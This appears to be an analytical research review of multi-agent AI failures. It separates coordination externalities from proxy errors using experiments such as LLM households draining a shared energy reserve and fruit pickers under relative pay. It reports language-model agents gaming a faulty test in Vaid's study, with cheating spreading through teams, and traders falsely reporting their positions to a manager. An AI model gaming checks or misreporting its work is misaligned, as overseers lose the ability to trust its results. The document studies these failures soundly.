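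This mistake is most likely when the experimenters' measure leaves out the same things as the agents' proxy. Using measures that someone else has chosen and the agents never see reduces the risk. In a simulation, the designers can define the true goal and measure it exactly. But as Meir and Parkes point out, another analyst might care about a different goal, and the same behaviour would then fall short of that goal by a different amount.

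## What have the closest tests found?

Only a few experiments include a benchmark or a change of incentives that could separate the causes of a collective failure. In one, AI agents drained a shared reserve that even selfish agents had good reason to preserve. In another, fruit pickers became at least 50 per cent more productive once their pay no longer depended on how they compared with colleagues. No experiment with AI agents appears to have varied both reward sharing and proxy quality, although several have varied one or the other.

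### Four households and one reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated four households that share an energy reserve, each run by a copy of the same language model. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus electricity a day and needs 10 kWh each night. Even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short. It can request the rest from the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Expensive electricity from the grid covers anything still missing.

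The reserve renews itself like a fish stock. If it holds S kWh and has room for K, it gains

rS(1 − S/K)

each day, where r is the rate of renewal. The gain is greatest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. Together the households are short of 11 kWh a night. The researchers set r so that the greatest possible daily gain was 13.75 kWh (abundance), 11 kWh (balance), or 10 or 9.17 kWh (two levels of scarcity).

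Even in the scarcest condition, saving the reserve would require each household to give up only about half a kWh a night. Once the reserve is empty, each household is short of 2.75 kWh every night, more than five times as much.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The instructions included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, "including you", but no request to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past withdrawals, and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

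The researchers tested small models from three families, GPT, Gemini and Grok, with ten runs per model in each condition. When electricity was abundant, all three left the reserve intact, so the instructions and reply format alone did not make them drain it. Under the greatest scarcity, the reserve was nearly exhausted in 29 of 30 runs. It had typically fallen below half full by the fifth to seventh round, and households took more than 90 per cent of their grid electricity in the second half of the run, so those that overdrew the reserve bore the consequences themselves.

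### Patient selfish users would have saved it

The two benchmarks are a planner acting for all four households and selfish optimisers who each act for their own household. Both are subject to the same renewal rules as the agents, and both count a kWh from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh of demand switched off.

Both also use a discount factor, the weight on the next round relative to the present one. Supply ten rounds from now counts about 60 per cent as much as supply in the present round if the factor is 0.95, and about 35 per cent as much if it is 0.90.

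The table shows the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. A score of 0 means the reserve never ended a night less than half full, and a score of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Who makes the choices | Abundance | Balance | Scarcity | Greater scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
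| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 or 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish optimisers, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish optimisers, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

At 0.95, the selfish optimisers keep the reserve at least half full, as the planner does. Each ignores the harm it does to the other three households, but the harm to its own household is enough to make it hold back. The language models had the same actions available but drained the reserve. A coordination externality among patient, rational users therefore does not explain their behaviour.

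The agents' shortfalls are close to those of selfish optimisers with discount factors of about 0.90 to 0.92. This looks like a horizon error, because each agent was told to keep its household supplied throughout the run.

This result is hard to fit into a distinction with only two categories. Specification error is an unlikely cause, because the true goal is a lasting supply for all four households and each agent was instructed to secure its part of that. A short horizon is not enough by itself either, since the planner preserves the reserve even at 0.90. A planner with four households and one reserve is much like a single household with a reserve a quarter of the size, so this degree of impatience would not do the same damage to a sole owner.

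### Can outcomes reveal impatience?

Another condition in the same experiment makes impatience a less convincing explanation. The researchers made the reserve renew faster and raised demand proportionally, keeping it at 1.2 times the maximum renewal. Compared with slow renewal, this change reduces the shortfall for selfish optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.193, but it increased the models' shortfalls to 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok.

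GPT therefore behaves like an optimiser whose discount factor is between 0.91 and 0.92 in one setting and below 0.90 in the other, although its instructions were the same in both. A fixed degree of impatience should produce roughly the same figure in each setting. The models may have misjudged how the reserve renews itself, which would also make them take too much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that their comparison does not estimate an internal discount factor.

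The selfish benchmark also has a weakness. The search behind it stops at one set of policies from which no household appears able to gain more than about 5 per cent by changing only its own policy, but other such sets may exist. A patient household that expects the others to drain the reserve may see little point in saving energy for them to take. These agents had no way to reassure one another, so if all four reasoned this way, the reserve could run out even though none of them was impatient.

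The researchers calculated what a planner would do but did not test a language model in that role. Having one copy of GPT control all four households could narrow down the explanations. If it still drained the reserve, conflict between the agents could not be the reason, and poor planning or a misunderstanding of renewal would be more likely. If it preserved the reserve, the interaction between separate agents would be the better explanation. The experiment also had no version in which the agents were responsible for the group's supply.

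The same difficulty arises in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which simulates a supply chain and attributes its language-model agents' mistakes to both short-sightedness and self-interest. When the researchers improved one upstream agent, that agent's costs fell but the total cost of the chain rose. This pattern disappeared when the agents shared information. Information does not by itself make an agent care about another's costs, so what looked like selfishness may have been a lack of knowledge.

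### Fruit pickers who held back

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) uses personnel records from a British fruit farm that changed how it paid its pickers. At first, the farm paid them according to how fast they worked relative to the average in the same field that day.

Suppose two pickers each pick 6 kg an hour and earn £6. If one speeds up to 9 kg, the average rises to 7.5 kg. The faster picker earns 6 × 9/7.5 = £7.20 and the other 6 × 6/7.5 = £4.80. The second picker's £1.20 loss, despite working at the same speed as before, is a coordination externality. Partway through the season, the farm switched to piece rates, a set amount per kilogram, so one picker's speed no longer affected anyone else's pay.

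The average worker's productivity was at least 50 per cent higher under piece rates than under relative pay. Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference to workers holding back under relative pay because fast picking harmed others. Workers held back more when more of their friends were in the same field. Under piece rates, working beside friends made no difference to productivity.

The researchers also studied a crop whose tall plants hid pickers from one another. On this crop, pickers did not hold back under relative pay, and the switch to piece rates did not clearly raise productivity. This comparison helps rule out other explanations, such as better weather or more practice later in the season, which should have raised productivity on both crops.

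Bandiera and colleagues reject pure altruism as the explanation for the pickers' restraint, because a picker who simply cared about friends' pay would have held back whether or not those friends could see. The pickers behaved more like the two selfish skippers who keep to an agreement because each can observe and punish a breach. A group whose members can see one another's work can thus act as if they shared a goal even when they don't.

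### Whose goal did the pickers serve?

Relative pay fixed the total wage. In the example, the two pickers earn £12 an hour between them at any speed, so if both slow down together, they earn the same for less effort. Holding back was good for the pickers as a group, but the farm got less fruit for the same money.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the burden of picking rises with the square of speed, and each picker gives the others' pay a weight w, as the boats did with each other's income. Every extra pound that a picker earns comes out of someone else's wage, so speeding up is worth only 1 − w times as much as it would be to a selfish picker. The speed at which it stops being worthwhile is then

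selfish speed × √(1 − w).

At a weight of 0.5, pickers work at 71 per cent of the selfish speed. At about 0.56, they work a third slower than the selfish speed, so a piece rate that restored it would raise productivity by 50 per cent. At a weight of 1, their only reason to pick is the fear of losing their jobs.

So relative pay also contained a specification error from the farm's point of view, because the pickers' combined pay did not depend on how much fruit they picked. A planner seeking the most pay for the least effort across the whole crew would have had them pick as slowly as the farm would tolerate. Rivalry between the pickers kept them working faster than that, much as rivalry between the boats helped fish buyers when they gained from each extra day at sea.

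The switch to piece rates stopped pickers from reducing one another's pay and made their combined pay rise with the harvest. Because it corrected both faults at once, nobody can divide the 50 per cent gain between the two causes.

The comparison between friends is more informative because the pay scheme stays the same. Under relative pay, pickers with closer ties to each other picked less fruit. Under piece rates, ties had no effect, because there was no externality for concern or retaliation to remove. Together the two comparisons come close to the two-by-two design described earlier. The main difference is that friends were not assigned at random, so pickers with many friends in the field may have differed in other ways. Kilograms per hour is also only a proxy for what a farmer wants, since hurried pickers can bruise fruit or leave some behind.

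### Experiments that change the agents' rewards

The AI organizations experiment did not vary the reward, and *Moloch's Bargain* had no version without competition. Some newer experiments do vary the reward.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies Holmström's problem of shared output to AI agents. An agent bears the cost of its own query but receives only a share of the value of the team's success. In one experiment, the researchers varied the cost and the agent's share separately. They fixed the partner's behaviour, so the agent's choice could not depend on a guess about whether its partner would do its part.

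With two agents and the payoffs in that experiment, team success is worth 1 unit in total. An agent with a share of 0.3 should accept a private cost of up to 0.3, while a planner would accept up to 1. Any effort that costs between 0.3 and 1 is worthwhile for the team but not for the agent. This gap is the coordination externality, and the experimenter can widen or close it without changing the task.

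In one test, team success fell from 93.3 per cent to zero. In another, it was zero at every cost level, so that test cannot show whether better incentives would have helped.

The researchers also varied the team reward and tested groups of up to ten agents. They recorded unsafe choices separately from team success, which a test for specification error requires, because a larger team reward might make a team more successful without making it safer. But the experiments changed only the reward's size and who received it, without comparing a good measure of success with a bad one. They therefore varied reward sharing together with cost and group size, but not with proxy quality.

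*Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) uses a design that could detect both kinds of harm in the same run. Two language-model traders work for a simulated firm for ten rounds. Each receives a private market signal that is correct 70 per cent of the time, and can share it or keep it. Each then takes a position and reports it to a manager, who sees only the report. Above them, a founder applies pressure on a scale from 0 to 4. At 4, the founder threatens to take capital away from whichever trader comes last in each round.

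The simulator records when a trader withholds a signal that would have raised the firm's value, and when a trader reports a position it does not hold. We would expect a coordination externality to cause withholding, because a trader who wants to finish first gains nothing by helping a rival. False reporting is closer to a specification error, because it exploits the gap between what the manager can see and what the trader did. An observer who tracked only the firm's profit could not tell the two apart.

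The researchers ran the experiment under two incentive regimes with the same simulated markets, so an easier market cannot explain a difference between the regimes. But the manager relies on the traders' reports under both regimes. To cross the two factors, the researchers would also need runs in which the manager could see the true positions.

The information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues also changed private rewards, adding a 10 per cent bonus for truthful sharing. Group revenue was both the measure and the goal, so the experiment had no specification error. In another version, the researchers hid how many tasks the other agents had completed. This made some models less competitive but deprived others of a useful sign of progress. As in the fruit fields, changing what agents could see of one another changed their behaviour even though their pay stayed the same.

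### Different interests, different tasks

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) compared agents whose interests agreed, partly agreed or conflicted. It covered more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios and scored the finished work separately from each agent's conduct. In some security scenarios, one agent had private orders to cover up a fact that only another agent could prove. Hiding the fact could still satisfy some of the checks on the finished work, so a good score there did not guarantee honest conduct.

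But the tasks changed along with the interests. Agents with common interests prepared legal documents or dealt with customer records, for example, while agents with opposed interests bid in auctions or negotiated contracts. If the second group behaves worse, the reason may be the kind of work rather than the conflict. A cleaner test would give agents the same contract to negotiate, once for the same client and once for opposing clients.

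Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This failure occurred even among agents with common interests, so it does not require a conflict of interest, although such a conflict can make an unchecked claim more dangerous.

### One faulty test, alone and in teams

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) held a bad proxy fixed and varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

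Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. This extra cheating came from the wording of the task, not from the presence of other agents. Only the teams' instructions included a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

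Teammates did matter once somebody had cheated. The agents worked from a shared record of earlier submissions, and 94 per cent of those who saw an accepted cheat in it went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated, although it was nearly always labelled as rejected.

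The faulty test is a specification error that any agent could exploit alone, and contact between agents makes exploitation much more common. It is not a coordination externality as defined here, because one agent's cheating does not lower a teammate's score and, if anything, helps the teammate pass. Nor is it miscoordination, since the agents' plans don't clash. Comparing teams with single agents would correctly detect an effect of interaction, but making the agents more loyal to one another would not address that effect.

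Better information about the proxy helped some models more than others. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

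Vaid's experiments do not vary how agents share rewards, but the same task could be used to study this. Agents in some teams could receive credit for their own accepted code, and agents in others for the team's total. Half the teams in each group would have a faulty test and half a sound one. If agents cheat mainly to get ahead of one another, pooling the credit should reduce cheating on the faulty test. If they cheat because the test rewards it, pooling should make little difference, and only a sound test would help.
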